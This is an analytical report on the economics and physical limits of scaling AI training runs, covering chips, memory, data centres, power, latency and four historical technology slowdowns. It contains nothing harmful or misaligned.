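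Competition can also make larger runs less attractive by making a developer's revenue depend less on how capable its model is. In *Power Couple?* (2026), a study of AI growth and renewable energy, this can happen when two developers first choose how capable to make their models and then set prices. The example above leaves this effect out because it fixes each developer's sales in advance. Cheap models may also push prices down. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* compares a developer whose compute grows 3.6-fold a year with one that always spends $1,000. The first developer's lead in training loss widens at first, then shrinks as returns diminish. If customers care about that lead, the price they will pay for the best model may eventually fall.

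Whether rivalry raises overall spending depends on how many customers a slightly better model attracts and how far prices fall when rivals catch up. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expects three or four companies with somewhat different models to keep healthy profit margins, as in cloud computing. They would then have both the money and the incentive to spend more on training than a monopolist would. But he has an interest in investors believing this, and the industry is too young for his prediction to have been tested.

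### AI that speeds up research

Hao and Merrill assume that a developer uses a trained model only to produce tokens for sale. They acknowledge that better models might also speed up improvements in chips and algorithms, an effect they leave out. If so, a developer would have a reason to train a model even if sales never covered its cost, because it would make the next one cheaper or better.

This already seems to be happening to some extent. The evaluation organisation METR estimated in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because of AI's help with research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the estimate.

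If AI doubled the pace of algorithmic progress, from threefold to ninefold a year, the best training budget at γ = −1 would grow about 3.0-fold a year instead of 1.9-fold. At γ = 0 it would still grow only slowly, since customers would pay little more for the better models. Developers could also use some of the faster progress in place of larger runs. Kaplan disclosed that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with less than 10²⁶ operations.

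### Altman's optimism and Dettmers's doubts

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, argued in the 2025 essay *Three Observations* that a model's intelligence is roughly the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, which implies steeply diminishing returns. But Altman also called the economic value of intelligence "super-exponential" and concluded that there was "no reason for exponentially increasing investment to stop in the near future".

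If value rises exponentially with intelligence, and intelligence rises with the logarithm of resources, then value rises as a power of resources. A power above one would make ever-larger runs profitable without limit. In Hao and Merrill's equations, that requires γ below about −3.3, far outside the range they consider. They doubt that Altman's claim about value is well defined, and say that he has "a clear agenda" as OpenAI's chief executive. Still, they accept that exponentially growing training spending could be profitable if efficiency also keeps improving exponentially and data doesn't run short.

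Recent models give Altman's view some support. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), reported pretraining losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and wrote that a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. A modest drop in loss can therefore make a model capable of a new kind of work. Hao and Merrill's smooth power law does not allow for clusters of customers with similar thresholds. If such clusters exist, a developer might see little return from several larger runs and then a large return from the next. But mathematical breakthroughs do not necessarily bring in revenue, and most customers may need something else.

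Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. This trend over time does not by itself show the return on a larger run, which depends on how much of the improvement came from extra compute rather than better methods.

Unlike Altman, the researcher Tim Dettmers argues that physical limits will probably stall hardware progress and so limit how far developers can scale up language models. Hao and Merrill test this by holding operations per dollar constant. Their upper bounds on spending growth fall to 4.66 times a year at γ = −1 (4.80 with the arithmetic corrected) and 3 times at γ = 0. They compare these bounds with current growth of 5 times a year and agree with Dettmers that it would be unprofitable. Comparing spending with compute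 causes less trouble here, because if chips stopped improving, compute could grow fivefold only if spending did too. Spending growth of 3.5 times a year would fit under the higher bound as printed, but converting algorithmic efficiency correctly lowers that bound to 1.6.

In *The End of GPU Scaling?*, Turck (2026) interviewed Dettmers and the computer scientist Dan Fu, and Fu replied that developers still leave much of the performance of existing chips unused. The stall has not arrived so far. Chip performance per dollar is growing faster than Hao and Merrill assumed. If the stall does come, developers might scale back plans for larger runs while chips are still plentiful, because a technical ceiling on chips would also reduce the profit from training.

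## How chips, power and construction limit supply

Larger training runs depend on six parts of the supply chain: fabricating processors, making memory, packaging the two together, building data centers, connecting them to the grid and generating electricity. Any of these can become a supply bottleneck, meaning a limit that more spending can relieve after a delay. Computing itself also has technical ceilings, but they are much further off.

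### Processors, packaging and memory

Chip factories print processors onto silicon wafers. Epoch AI estimates that the Taiwanese company TSMC has about 90% of the world's advanced fabrication capacity, and that 3.2–3.5 million advanced wafers were available for chips shipped in 2025. The four largest designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used only about 12% of them. Phones, PCs and networking equipment used much of the rest, so AI companies could get more wafers by outbidding other buyers.

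AI chips can't keep taking a larger share of wafers indefinitely. TSMC's wafer capacity grew only 8% a year from 2014 to 2023, while its capital spending grew 15% a year. Even if total capacity now grew by 20% a year, a yearly doubling in AI's use of wafers would raise its share from 12% in 2025 to more than 90% in 2029. After that, the number of wafers for AI could grow no faster than total capacity.

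TSMC decides how fast wafer capacity grows, and a new fab takes four to five years. In 2026 the company raised its sales growth forecast to 44% but left its capital budget unchanged (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged*, 2026). That budget, $60–64 billion, was already a record, according to Zhang in *台积电法说会* ("TSMC earnings call"). Analysts on average expect $75 billion in 2027, about a fifth more, which would add only about 11% to wafer capacity if the past relationship between spending and capacity holds. TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, said that nearly 25 projects were under construction. But he also said that the gap between supply and demand was still large, and that he couldn't tell whether it would widen or narrow because customers kept asking for more, as Zheng (2026) reports in *台积电季度净利润创新高* ("TSMC's quarterly profit hits a record").

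Advanced packaging, which joins the processor and its memory on a thin layer of silicon wiring, was the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). TSMC also decides how much to expand packaging. Its capacity rose from 13,000–16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to 35,000–40,000 a year later and 65,000–75,000 at the end of 2025. The 2025 increase was nearly 90%, although TSMC had announced plans for 60% a year. The shortage eased during 2025, and the newsletter techsoda reported further easing in the first half of 2026 in *Cortex Advisory Research Note #3*. The bottleneck that looked serious to forecasters in 2024 therefore lasted only a year or two.

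Memory then became the scarcest component. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of stacked memory chips that supply data fast enough to keep a processor busy. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of it. Micron estimated the HBM market at $18 billion in 2024 and $35 billion in 2025, though part of that growth may reflect higher prices. Newer processors also need more of it. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes, about twice as much as the earlier H200.

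In May 2026 Epoch AI expected the memory shortage to last through 2027. SK Hynix now expects it to last through 2030 and has already signed long-term agreements for more than half of its 2027 and 2028 capacity, according to Evertiq's *SK hynix expects memory shortage to last through 2030* (2026). SK Hynix has an interest in customers believing this forecast because it sells long-term contracts, but it is also spending as if it expects the shortage to last. *SK Hynix accelerates Yongin fab timeline by 12 years* (Wang, 2026) reports that the company has brought forward the timeline for its Yongin site by 12 years and still doesn't expect to meet demand.

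Customers have reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines, so a lack of money doesn't explain the shortage. New plants take time to build. The company's Indiana plant, which will package HBM, should begin cleanroom operations in the second half of 2028 and volume production in the third quarter of 2029, according to The Korea Times' *SK Hynix to start US AI chip output in 2029* (2026).

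### Buildings and electricity

Cloud companies and AI developers decide when to build data centres, usually with lenders' help. The largest in November 2026 was Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle site, with about 1.04 gigawatts of power for its computers, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* puts the time from the start of construction to the first gigawatt at between 1 and 3.6 years.

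Expanding the grid can take longer. US data centres of all kinds had about 40 GW of capacity in 2024, and Epoch AI judged that this could grow by 10–30% a year. At that time, connecting a new power station to the grid took about five years on average, completing a transmission line took about ten years, and getting a transformer delivered could take two. Utilities, grid operators and regulators control most of these steps, and a local ban can stop a project. Developers can avoid some of the delay by building beside a power station. Amazon contracted for up to 960 megawatts (MW) from a nuclear plant next to its Pennsylvania campus, but two utilities objected that the arrangement avoided paying a share of grid costs.

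Generating electricity is easier than delivering it. Companies can build gas and solar plants in under two years, and the United States added an average of 25 GW of gas capacity a year in the 2000s. Epoch AI estimated that power infrastructure would cost about 40% as much as the chips it supplies by 2030. A developer that can pay for the chips can afford this extra cost. In December 2025, Epoch AI researchers argued that power is less of a bottleneck than most people think.

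The scale of AI's power demand could still become a problem. Total AI power capacity reached about 30 GW worldwide at the end of 2025, close to the peak demand of New York State, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. If computing capacity keeps growing 2.3-fold a year and chips become 40% more efficient each year, AI will need about 1.6 times as much power every year. Worldwide demand would pass 100 GW in 2028 and reach about 360 GW at the end of 2030, equal to 30% of US generating capacity. Epoch AI thought going much beyond 100 GW in the United States would take unprecedented effort.

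### Epoch AI's four constraints

In 2024 Epoch AI combined these limits in *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* For power and chips, its researchers projected the total supply in 2030 from suppliers' plans and past growth. They then estimated the share that one developer could devote to a single training run and converted that share into operations, assuming a run of two to nine months. They also estimated how much training data would exist and how far communication delays would limit a run. The ranges in the table come from simulations that varied all the uncertain figures together.

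| Constraint | Available to one run in 2030 | Largest possible run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power | 2–45 GW | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20–400 million H100 equivalents | 1 × 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 400 trillion–20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | minimum delay per layer of the model | 3 × 10³⁰ to 1 × 10³² |

Epoch AI concluded that a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030 under the combined constraints. The largest runs, at about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2024, would also reach that size by 2030 if they kept growing fourfold a year. Power seemed likely to be the tightest limit, followed by chips.

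Epoch AI estimated the power needed for the 2030 run by scaling up from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which was trained on 16,000 H100s that needed 27 MW, including cooling and other equipment. The 2030 run would use 5,000 times as much compute. But Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as efficient, lower-precision arithmetic to double that gain and runs to last three times as long, which together would cut the power needed by a factor of 24, to about 6 GW. It also expected US data centres to have about 90 GW in 2030, with 60 GW going to uses other than AI. If one developer controlled a third of the remaining 30 GW and put 80% of it into one run, that run would have 8 GW.

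So the result depends heavily on a developer using about 26% of all AI capacity for a single run. At the 2.5% that frontier runs currently use, the study's median estimate for chips would fall from 9 × 10²⁹ to about 9 × 10²⁸ FLOP, less than half of what the trend requires. The study shows what a developer could do by committing a much larger share of capacity to one run than developers have so far.

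Supply has grown faster than the study's central case. Epoch AI had expected the United States to have about 30 GW of AI data centres by 2030. If the country had half of the world's AI capacity, as Epoch AI assumed in later work, it already had about 15 GW at the end of 2025. Chip companies had sold about 20 million H100 equivalents by then. At 2.3-fold growth a year, the world would have about 565 million at the end of 2029. 26% of that is nearly 150 million, compared with the study's median estimate of 100 million.

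Epoch AI and EPRI, a research institute for the electricity industry, later estimated demand instead of supply in *Scaling Intelligence* (2025). They started with training compute growing by a factor of 4–5 a year and allowed for more efficient chips and slightly longer runs. They concluded that the power needed for the largest training run would grow by a factor of 2.2–2.9 a year and reach 4–16 GW in 2030. Epoch AI also reports that the power needs of leading AI supercomputers have doubled every year and would reach 9 GW in 2030 if that trend continued.

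Both figures fall within the 2–45 GW that the 2024 study estimated one developer could obtain. But the EPRI paper did not model supply bottlenecks in detail, and Epoch AI cautions that the upper end may not be feasible by 2030. The largest site now planned, Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin, should have about 2.3 GW for its computers in 2028, or 2.7 GW with cooling and other overhead. Even a 4 GW run would need a larger site or several linked ones. Epoch AI has outlined a 10 GW run spread over a dozen sites, though it expects developers to build multi-gigawatt sites first.

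### Communication delays and the minimum energy of computing

More chips can't speed up a training run indefinitely, because some of its steps have to happen in order. A language model consists of layers, each of which works on the output of the one before. In a large model, many chips share a layer and must exchange results before the next layer can start. The training data also goes through the model in batches, and the model's parameters change after each one. A run therefore takes at least

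number of batches × number of layers × delay per layer

Larger batches reduce the number of training steps, but beyond a certain size they add little to what the model learns. Epoch AI assumed batches of 60 million tokens, its guess for GPT-4's batch size. It estimated that each layer needs eight rounds of calculation and communication per batch, at about 14 microseconds each, or about 110 microseconds per layer.

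With a slightly longer delay of 120 microseconds per layer, the largest model a developer could train in nine months under the Chinchilla rule has 700 trillion parameters. Training it would require 6 × 10³¹ FLOP and 14 quadrillion tokens, or about 230 million batches. Each batch could take a tenth of a second, which is enough time for about 850 layers.

This assumes that all the chips sharing a layer sit in the same server. A run this large would need communication between servers, which raises the delay to about 400 microseconds per layer and lowers the limit to 7 × 10³⁰ FLOP. Epoch AI assumed that the number of layers grows with the cube root of model size, so the limit varies with the delay to the power of −3/2. Halving the delay or doubling the batch size would raise the limit 2.8-fold.

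The largest run listed in *Power & grid demand*, an unofficial copy of Epoch AI's data, is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The latency limit of 3 × 10³⁰ to 1 × 10³² FLOP is 6,000 to 200,000 times higher. If training compute grew fivefold a year, it would take another five to eight years to reach that limit.

Engineers may be able to raise this ceiling. Light travels almost three kilometres through optical fibre in 14 microseconds, so the speed of light accounts for very little of the delay inside a server. Most of the delay comes from chips and communication software. Larger servers, more direct connections and models with fewer layers could all help.

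Distance matters more when a training run spans a continent. Epoch AI considered data centres on an 11,000-kilometre loop of fibre, where the exchange after each batch takes at least 110 milliseconds. Such a network could process at most 240 million batches in 300 days, which, with the same batch size as before, again limits the run to about 6 × 10³¹ FLOP. More spending cannot shorten this minimum delay, because the speed of light in fibre sets it, but larger batches would raise the limit.

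Physics also sets a minimum energy for ordinary computing. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information must release about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat at room temperature. An H100 and its supporting equipment draw 1,700 watts and perform up to 2 × 10¹⁵ low-precision operations per second, or about 8.5 × 10⁻¹³ joules per operation. If each operation erases 100 bits (a rough assumption), the hardware uses about three million times the minimum. Efficiency could then improve by 40% a year for another 44 years before reaching that minimum.

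Conventional chips will probably stop improving well before that, because they also lose energy in their wiring and through leaking transistors. If their efficiency could rise only 100-fold, the current rate of improvement would last about 14 years.

A limit on chips' energy efficiency would make further growth in compute more expensive but would not by itself stop it. Five times the compute in a run of the same length would need five times the power. At the H100's efficiency and peak speed, the combined average output of all US power stations in 2023 would support a nine-month run of about 1.3 × 10³¹ FLOP. That is within the range of the latency limit, so without better chips, a shortage of electricity would stop larger runs at about the same point as latency or earlier.

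### Longer lead times

Growth may slow long before it reaches these ceilings, because larger projects take longer. In a newsletter essay with figures up to mid-2025, Epoch AI argued that investors won't pay for a thousandfold increase in compute at once. They are more likely to finance a tenfold increase, see what the resulting product earns, and then decide whether to finance the next. Each increase also requires a kind of construction that takes longer than the last.

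| What the developer needs | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | under $30 million | about 0 |
| Purchased chips | $30 million–$1 billion | about 6 months |
| A new data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| A very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| A major fab upgrade | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new advanced fab | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

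Between the first and last rows of the table, investment rises about 10,000-fold and the lead time grows by four to five years, or roughly one year for every tenfold increase in investment. OpenAI had more than $15 billion worth of compute, and that value was growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate it would reach a trillion dollars around 2030, but Epoch AI moved its estimate to about 2035 to account for the longer lead times.

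That five-year delay is longer than the rule of one extra year per tenfold increase in investment suggests. Growing from $15 billion to $1 trillion takes less than two tenfold steps, so adding a year for each would give a date of about 2032. Epoch AI reached the later date by letting the delays accumulate from one round of investment to the next. The essay also mentions that lead times might grow by "4 months instead of 8 months" per tenfold increase, which doesn't match the central estimate of a year.

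Epoch AI acknowledged other reasons the slowdown might be smaller. Better benchmarks could show investors what a model is worth before it goes on sale, and developers could apply for permits before they have funding. Some projects also move much faster than usual, such as xAI's Colossus data centre, which was completed in 122 days. But a shortage of trained workers could make the delays worse. The forecast applies to a developer's total compute, so training runs could keep up their fivefold growth for another one or two years.

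Data centre construction has not slowed as the essay predicted. According to Epoch AI, the computing capacity of the largest single site grew 3.3-fold a year from August 2024 to June 2026, doubling every seven months. The estimate uses only ten observations, several of them from the same sites as they expanded, and simulations of the measurement error gave annual growth of between 2.3-fold and 5.1-fold. The highest power capacity at any single site grew about 2.3-fold a year over nearly the same period, doubling every ten months, so the rest of the growth in computing capacity came from chips that deliver about 40% more computing per watt each year.

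Lead times for particular sites have also stayed about the same or shortened. The essay cited Meta's Hyperion as an example of a very slow project, due for completion in late 2029 or 2030. Epoch AI's November 2026 list gives a completion date of 2028. OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, was supposed to reach 1.2 GW in 2026, and by November it had 824 MW for its computers, or about 1.15 GW with typical overheads. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's spending on compute is now growing about threefold a year, faster than the 2.2-fold growth in the forecast. If the value of OpenAI's compute stock grew at the same rate as its spending, that value would reach a trillion dollars around 2029, but the two rates can differ because spending includes rent and running costs.

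The argument may be stronger for chips and memory, where SK Hynix's shortage already extends to 2030, but even there the evidence is mixed. TSMC plans to start volume production at an additional fab in Tainan in the first half of 2028, less than two years after the October 2026 earnings call, although planning presumably began earlier. It has also moved up production at its second Arizona fab to the third quarter of 2027.

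The next two years will test the forecast for data centres more clearly. In June 2026 Epoch AI expected no site to be much larger than SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027, when two larger sites would open and bring a return to the trend. If they open on schedule, the largest site will have about 3.7 million H100 equivalents in January 2028. That is still about 30% below the fitted trend line. It would also mean growth of only 2.2 times a year from the 1.1 million that Epoch AI expected Colossus 2 to reach in July 2026. This growth looks slow partly because Colossus 2 was above the trend line to begin with. A delay of six months or more at both new sites would be much better evidence that lead times are slowing the growth of compute.

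## Four past technology trends and why they stopped

The cause of a slowdown is easier to establish in hindsight. Processor clock speeds, airliner speeds, American electricity use and the construction of long-distance fibre-optic lines all grew quickly for years, and their industries planned for more growth. Chip designers then ran into heat they could not remove cheaply. Airlines could have bought much faster aircraft, but almost none did. In electricity, technology stopped improving and fuel became more expensive, which raised prices and weakened demand. Fibre companies built far more capacity than the existing traffic needed.

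### Processor clock speed

A processor runs instructions in time with an internal clock, so a faster clock makes most programs run faster. Intel's 8088 chip ran at 5 megahertz (MHz, millions of cycles per second) in 1979, and its fastest Pentium 4 ran at 3.8 gigahertz (GHz, billions) in 2004, according to Gruener, in *Intel cancels top-speed Pentium 4 chip*. Clock speed therefore rose 760-fold in 25 years, or about 30% a year.

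Clock speeds grew even faster in the 1990s. *Microprocessors for the New Millennium* (Gelsinger, 2001) reported a 50-fold increase in a decade, with a factor of about 13 from better manufacturing and 4 from better chip design. Gelsinger, who worked at Intel, predicted that processors would reach 20 to 30 GHz by 2010. Bold forecasts seemed reasonable because an earlier Intel forecast had been far too low. In 1989 the company had predicted a little over 250 MHz for the year 2000, but the Pentium 4 was released in 2000 at up to 1.5 GHz.

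The chip industry also published a joint plan, the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS). Kahng (2002) reproduced the clock speeds from its 2001 edition. Later figures appear in the ITRS *Executive Summary* (2005, 2007).

| Forecast | Clock speed in 2010 | Later forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Gelsinger, 2001 | 20–30 GHz | none |
| Roadmap, 2001 edition | 11.5 GHz | 28.8 GHz in 2016 |
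| Roadmap, 2005 edition | 15.1 GHz | 73.1 GHz in 2020 |
| Roadmap, 2007 edition | 5.9 GHz | 12.4 GHz in 2020 |

The 2005 edition forecast a higher clock speed for 2010 than the 2001 edition had, although Intel had already abandoned its 4 GHz Pentium. It also gave a speed of 5.2 GHz for 2005 itself. The roadmap's numbers were targets as well as forecasts, which may explain some of the optimism. The 2007 edition cut the expected growth from 17% to 8% a year, citing the recent slowdown and a limit of 200 watts per chip. The new forecast was still too high for desktop computers, since Intel's desktop chips had a base speed below 4 GHz in 2010.

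Clock speeds had risen for so long because smaller transistors were faster and used less energy. In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues worked out the effects of shrinking a transistor and lowering its voltage by the same factor, k. The National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) gives 1.4 as the typical value of k for one generation of chips, which means that about twice as many transistors fit into the same area and each can switch 1.4 times as fast.

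The energy for one switch is proportional to the circuit's capacitance (the charge it needs per volt) times the square of the voltage. Capacitance falls by a factor of k and the square of the voltage by k², so the energy falls by a factor of k³, or about 2.7. This exactly offsets the extra switching, so a square millimetre of chip gives off no more heat than before. This relationship, called Dennard scaling, no longer holds if the voltage stays the same.

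| Change per generation | Voltage falls with size | Voltage stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors per unit area | 2× | 2× |
| Switching speed | 1.4× | 1.4× |
| Energy per switch | 0.36× | 0.71× |
| Heat per unit area | 1× | 2× |

Leakage current prevented designers from lowering the voltage any further. A transistor blocks current with an energy barrier, and its threshold voltage is the height of that barrier. Heat gives some electrons enough energy to cross the barrier even when the transistor is off. Lowering the threshold by 100 millivolts lets about ten times as much current leak through. Leakage hardly mattered when thresholds were around 800 millivolts, but lowering them to 400 would multiply it by about 10,000.

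By the 90-nanometre generation, which Intel was introducing in 2004, leakage had begun to affect the whole chip's power use, so designers largely stopped lowering the threshold voltage. They also had to keep the supply voltage up, because a transistor's speed depends on the gap between the two. Horowitz, Alon and colleagues point out in *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS* that Dennard had noted this limit in the original 1974 paper.

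Designers had also raised clock speeds faster than transistors improved, by dividing the work into shorter steps. A clock cycle lasted 60–90 basic switching delays at the end of the 1980s, but only 12–25 in 2003–2004. This raised clock speed several-fold, but designers could not repeat it indefinitely, because each step still has to do some work. The shorter steps also made chips hotter. Horowitz and colleagues found that power per unit area rose 30-fold while the industry was roughly following Dennard's rules. Chips were approaching 130 watts, which the National Research Council gives as the limit for air cooling.

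Intel's decisions in 2004 are good evidence that power was the cause. The company scrapped Tejas, its next Pentium, and brought forward chips with two processors, or cores, by 12 to 18 months. R&D World's *Intel Scraps Tejas, Will Focus On Dual-Core Processors* attributed the decision to power consumption and difficulty making high-frequency chips. Later that year Intel cancelled the 4 GHz Pentium 4. In *Larger cache to keep Pentium 4 competitive until arrival of dual-cores*, an Intel marketing manager told Tom's Hardware, "It was not that we couldn't get there," and explained that performance and power no longer scaled well together.

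The limit was therefore power consumption rather than a fixed maximum frequency. Hobbyists were already running Pentium 4s at 6 GHz, according to CDRinfo's *Intel kills plans for 4GHz Pentium*. But across Intel's chips from the i486 to the Pentium 4, after adjusting for better manufacturing, power consumption rose in proportion to performance raised to the exponent 1.73. Doubling performance through design alone would thus take about 3.3 times the power. Expensive cooling could raise the limit for a few machines, but no amount of money could make a 20 GHz chip practical for an ordinary office computer. This fits the definition of a technical ceiling, as long as the ceiling refers to clock speed at a practical level of power.

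Weak demand is a poor explanation for why clock speeds stopped rising. An analyst quoted by CDRinfo expected Intel to sell only a few thousand 4 GHz chips because dual-core chips were due within months. Buyers still wanted faster computers, and manufacturers provided them by adding cores. If the same 1.73 relationship holds, two cores that each run at half speed use about 40% less power than one core at full speed. They finish the same work in the same time if programmers can split it evenly.

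Splitting the work among cores was often difficult. The National Research Council found that single-processor performance had grown about 100-fold per decade before 2004 and only about twofold per decade afterwards. By 2010 it was about a tenth of what the old trend would have given. Esmaeilzadeh, Blem and colleagues argued in *Power challenges may end the multicore era* that adding cores also eventually runs into the power limit. Still, The Shape of Code's *CPU frequency not relevant to SPEC benchmark performance* (2025) found that scores on a standard processor test kept rising from 2017 to 2024, and that clock speed did not contribute to the rise. AI training benefited especially from the move to more cores, because developers can divide its calculations among thousands of them.

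An observer in 2001 could have seen the problem coming. In the same paper, Gelsinger extended existing trends to 2008 and found that chips would need impossibly large amounts of power. He recommended putting several processors on one chip, yet still predicted 20 to 30 GHz. But when chips were also getting too hot in the 1980s, engineers had solved the problem by switching to CMOS circuits, which cut power use at least tenfold. Nobody could tell from the warning signs in 2001 whether someone would find another such solution.

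### Airliner cruising speed

The Douglas DC-3 of 1936 cruised at about 180 knots (330 km/h) and the DC-7 of the 1950s at about 310 knots. The Boeing 707, a jet that entered service in 1958, reached 525 knots, according to the MIT School of Engineering's *Why hasn’t commercial air travel gotten any faster since the 1960s?* Cruising speed almost tripled in 22 years. At that rate, airliners would have reached about 1,500 knots by 1980.

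Governments expected speeds to keep rising. Britain and France developed Concorde, which flew at just over twice the speed of sound, or about 1,180 knots. The United States funded a larger supersonic airliner, the Boeing 2707, until Congress cancelled it in 1971. Airlines took out options on more than 70 Concordes, but only 14 entered commercial service, all with British Airways and Air France, which flew them until 2003. Most airliners today cruise at 480 to 510 knots, a little slower than the 707.

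Supersonic flight was possible, so airliners must have stopped getting faster because of cost, regulation or passengers' preferences. Fuel explains why airlines did not make ordinary jets slightly faster. Below the speed of sound, drag rises roughly with the square of speed, so flying 10% faster takes about 21% more energy over the same distance, as Slate points out. Slate also found that a flight from Washington to Miami took 45 minutes longer than in 1973. Slower cruising accounts for only about nine of those minutes, based on flying about 800 nautical miles at 480 knots instead of 525. Congestion and more cautious timetables are likely explanations for the rest.

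Drag increases much more sharply near the speed of sound, where the aircraft starts creating shock waves. MiGFlug's *Mach 2 to Mach 0.85* (2026), an article from a company that sells flights in fighter jets, estimates that flying at twice the speed of sound takes four to five times as much fuel per passenger-mile. If fuel makes up a quarter of the cost of an ordinary flight, the extra fuel alone would raise the total cost by 75–100%.

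Earlier increases in speed had paid for themselves, because a faster aircraft can make more trips. The Geography of Transport Systems calculates that a 707 could provide 240% more passenger-kilometres in a year than a DC-7 flying the same number of hours. Higher speed accounted for a factor of about 1.7, and additional seats accounted for most of the rest.

Concorde's speed did not make up for its small number of seats. With 100 seats at 2,180 km/h, it provided 218,000 seat-kilometres per hour of flight. A Boeing 747 with 400 seats at about 900 km/h provided 360,000. An airline that wanted to carry more people was better off with the slower aircraft, even before fuel costs.

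Concorde could still have been profitable if passengers had paid enough for the time it saved. Boom Supersonic's *Why hasn’t airline travel gotten any faster since the 1960s?* says tickets eventually cost $20,000 in 2016 dollars and argues that it was hard to find 100 people who could afford this for routine travel. If that price covered a return trip between London and New York, saving about four hours each way, and a comfortable seat on an ordinary jet cost $5,000, the passenger would have paid almost $1,900 for each hour saved. Few people value their time that highly. Boom is developing its own supersonic airliner, so it has a reason to blame Concorde's old technology, but the small number of Concordes in service fits its account.

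Rules against sonic booms also reduced the market. The United States banned civil supersonic flight over land in 1973, which ruled out routes such as New York to Los Angeles. With more routes, manufacturers could have spread their development costs over more aircraft. But the rules did not apply over the Atlantic, where Concorde had no supersonic competitor for some of the world's richest passengers and still did not attract other airlines. The NESS (2017) argues that a quieter boom would not be enough to revive supersonic travel unless the cost also fell.

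Passengers still wanted speed, so this was not demand saturation in the strict sense. The price of extra speed rose steeply near the speed of sound, and too few people would pay it. An AI developer faces a similar decision when it could buy a larger training run but expects it to cost more than it earns. Cheaper supersonic flight could therefore restart the trend. Boom hopes to introduce a Mach 1.7 airliner with 65–80 seats in 2029, according to MiGFlug. It would be slower than Concorde, and its smaller cabin should be easier to fill.

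Aeronautical engineers knew about the extra drag long before Concorde flew. The projects' funding was another sign, since governments paid for most of the development while airlines held options they could give up. Pan Am and TWA gave up theirs in January 1973, several months before the oil crisis. They had been flying the 747 since 1970, and it offered passengers lower fares instead of shorter flights.

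### Electricity use in the United States

US electricity use grew about 7% a year for decades until the early 1970s, doubling roughly every ten years. According to Electricity Forum's *Energy efficiency will slow demand*, electricity kept getting cheaper from 1900 to the 1970s. Utilities met rising demand by building larger and more efficient power stations, which lowered the cost of each kilowatt-hour. Regulators passed much of the saving on to customers, who then bought more appliances and used more power. Utilities came to treat 7% growth as normal and ordered new plants accordingly.

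Power station technology stopped improving while demand for electricity was still growing. A conventional power station burns fuel to make steam, which drives a turbine. Hotter steam at higher pressure lets the station turn more of the heat into electricity, but also weakens and corrodes the metal parts. American fossil-fuel plants converted on average about 24% of their fuel's energy into electricity in 1950 and 32% in 1960, then barely improved over the next two decades. Very large units also broke down more often, so building bigger ones no longer reliably reduced costs.

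*Forward into the Past* (1992) studied almost all American fossil-fuel generating capacity from 1948 to 1987. Fuel efficiency and output per worker rose quickly until the late 1960s and then fell, especially at newly built plants, so the aging of old plants alone cannot explain the decline. Pollution rules may explain part of it, because the equipment that cleans a plant's exhaust uses power and needs workers. But engineers had evidently lost their usual means of offsetting the extra power and labor.

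Richard Hirsh, a historian of the electricity industry, argues that this stagnation left utilities unable to absorb the economic and regulatory shocks of the 1970s. The most serious shock was the rise in fuel prices after the 1973 oil embargo. In earlier decades, better plants might have offset some of the increase. Instead, utilities had to ask regulators for higher prices, and the price of electricity rose roughly 50% after inflation between 1973 and 1982.

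Demand growth fell to between 2% and 3% a year over the following decade. Customers insulated buildings, bought more efficient equipment and used electricity more carefully now that it was no longer getting cheaper. The economy also grew more slowly, so electricity use would have grown more slowly even at constant prices. The timing suggests that higher prices mattered, but it isn't enough to separate their effect from that of slower economic growth.

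Utilities were slow to accept the change. In 1974 they still expected peak demand to grow by more than 7% a year over the next decade. They lowered the forecast year after year, but growth still fell short. The mistake was costly because a large power station, particularly a nuclear one, could take ten years to build. Demand would have almost doubled in that time at 7% a year, but it grew at 2.5% and rose by 28%. A utility that had built for 7% growth would have had about 50% more capacity than it needed.

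American utilities cancelled more than 100 nuclear reactor orders, including every order placed after 1973. Rising construction costs, higher interest rates and stricter safety rules contributed, so the cancellations alone can't show how far demand had fallen short. But utilities also cancelled coal plants, and they would have had a much stronger case for finishing expensive reactors if demand had kept doubling every decade.

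Electricity is therefore a mixed case. The efficiency of steam plants had come close to a technical ceiling, but utilities could still produce more electricity by building more plants, although the new plants would not be cheaper. Higher costs raised prices, and customers used less electricity than the old trend implied. More expensive fuel would have slowed demand even if the technology had kept improving, though probably not as much.

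The earliest warning was in power station efficiency, which had been almost flat for a decade before the oil embargo while electricity use was still growing at 7%. Most managers had the figures for their own plants. According to Hirsh, they either did not recognise how serious the technical problems were or did not want to believe it, and concentrated on financial and public relations issues instead.

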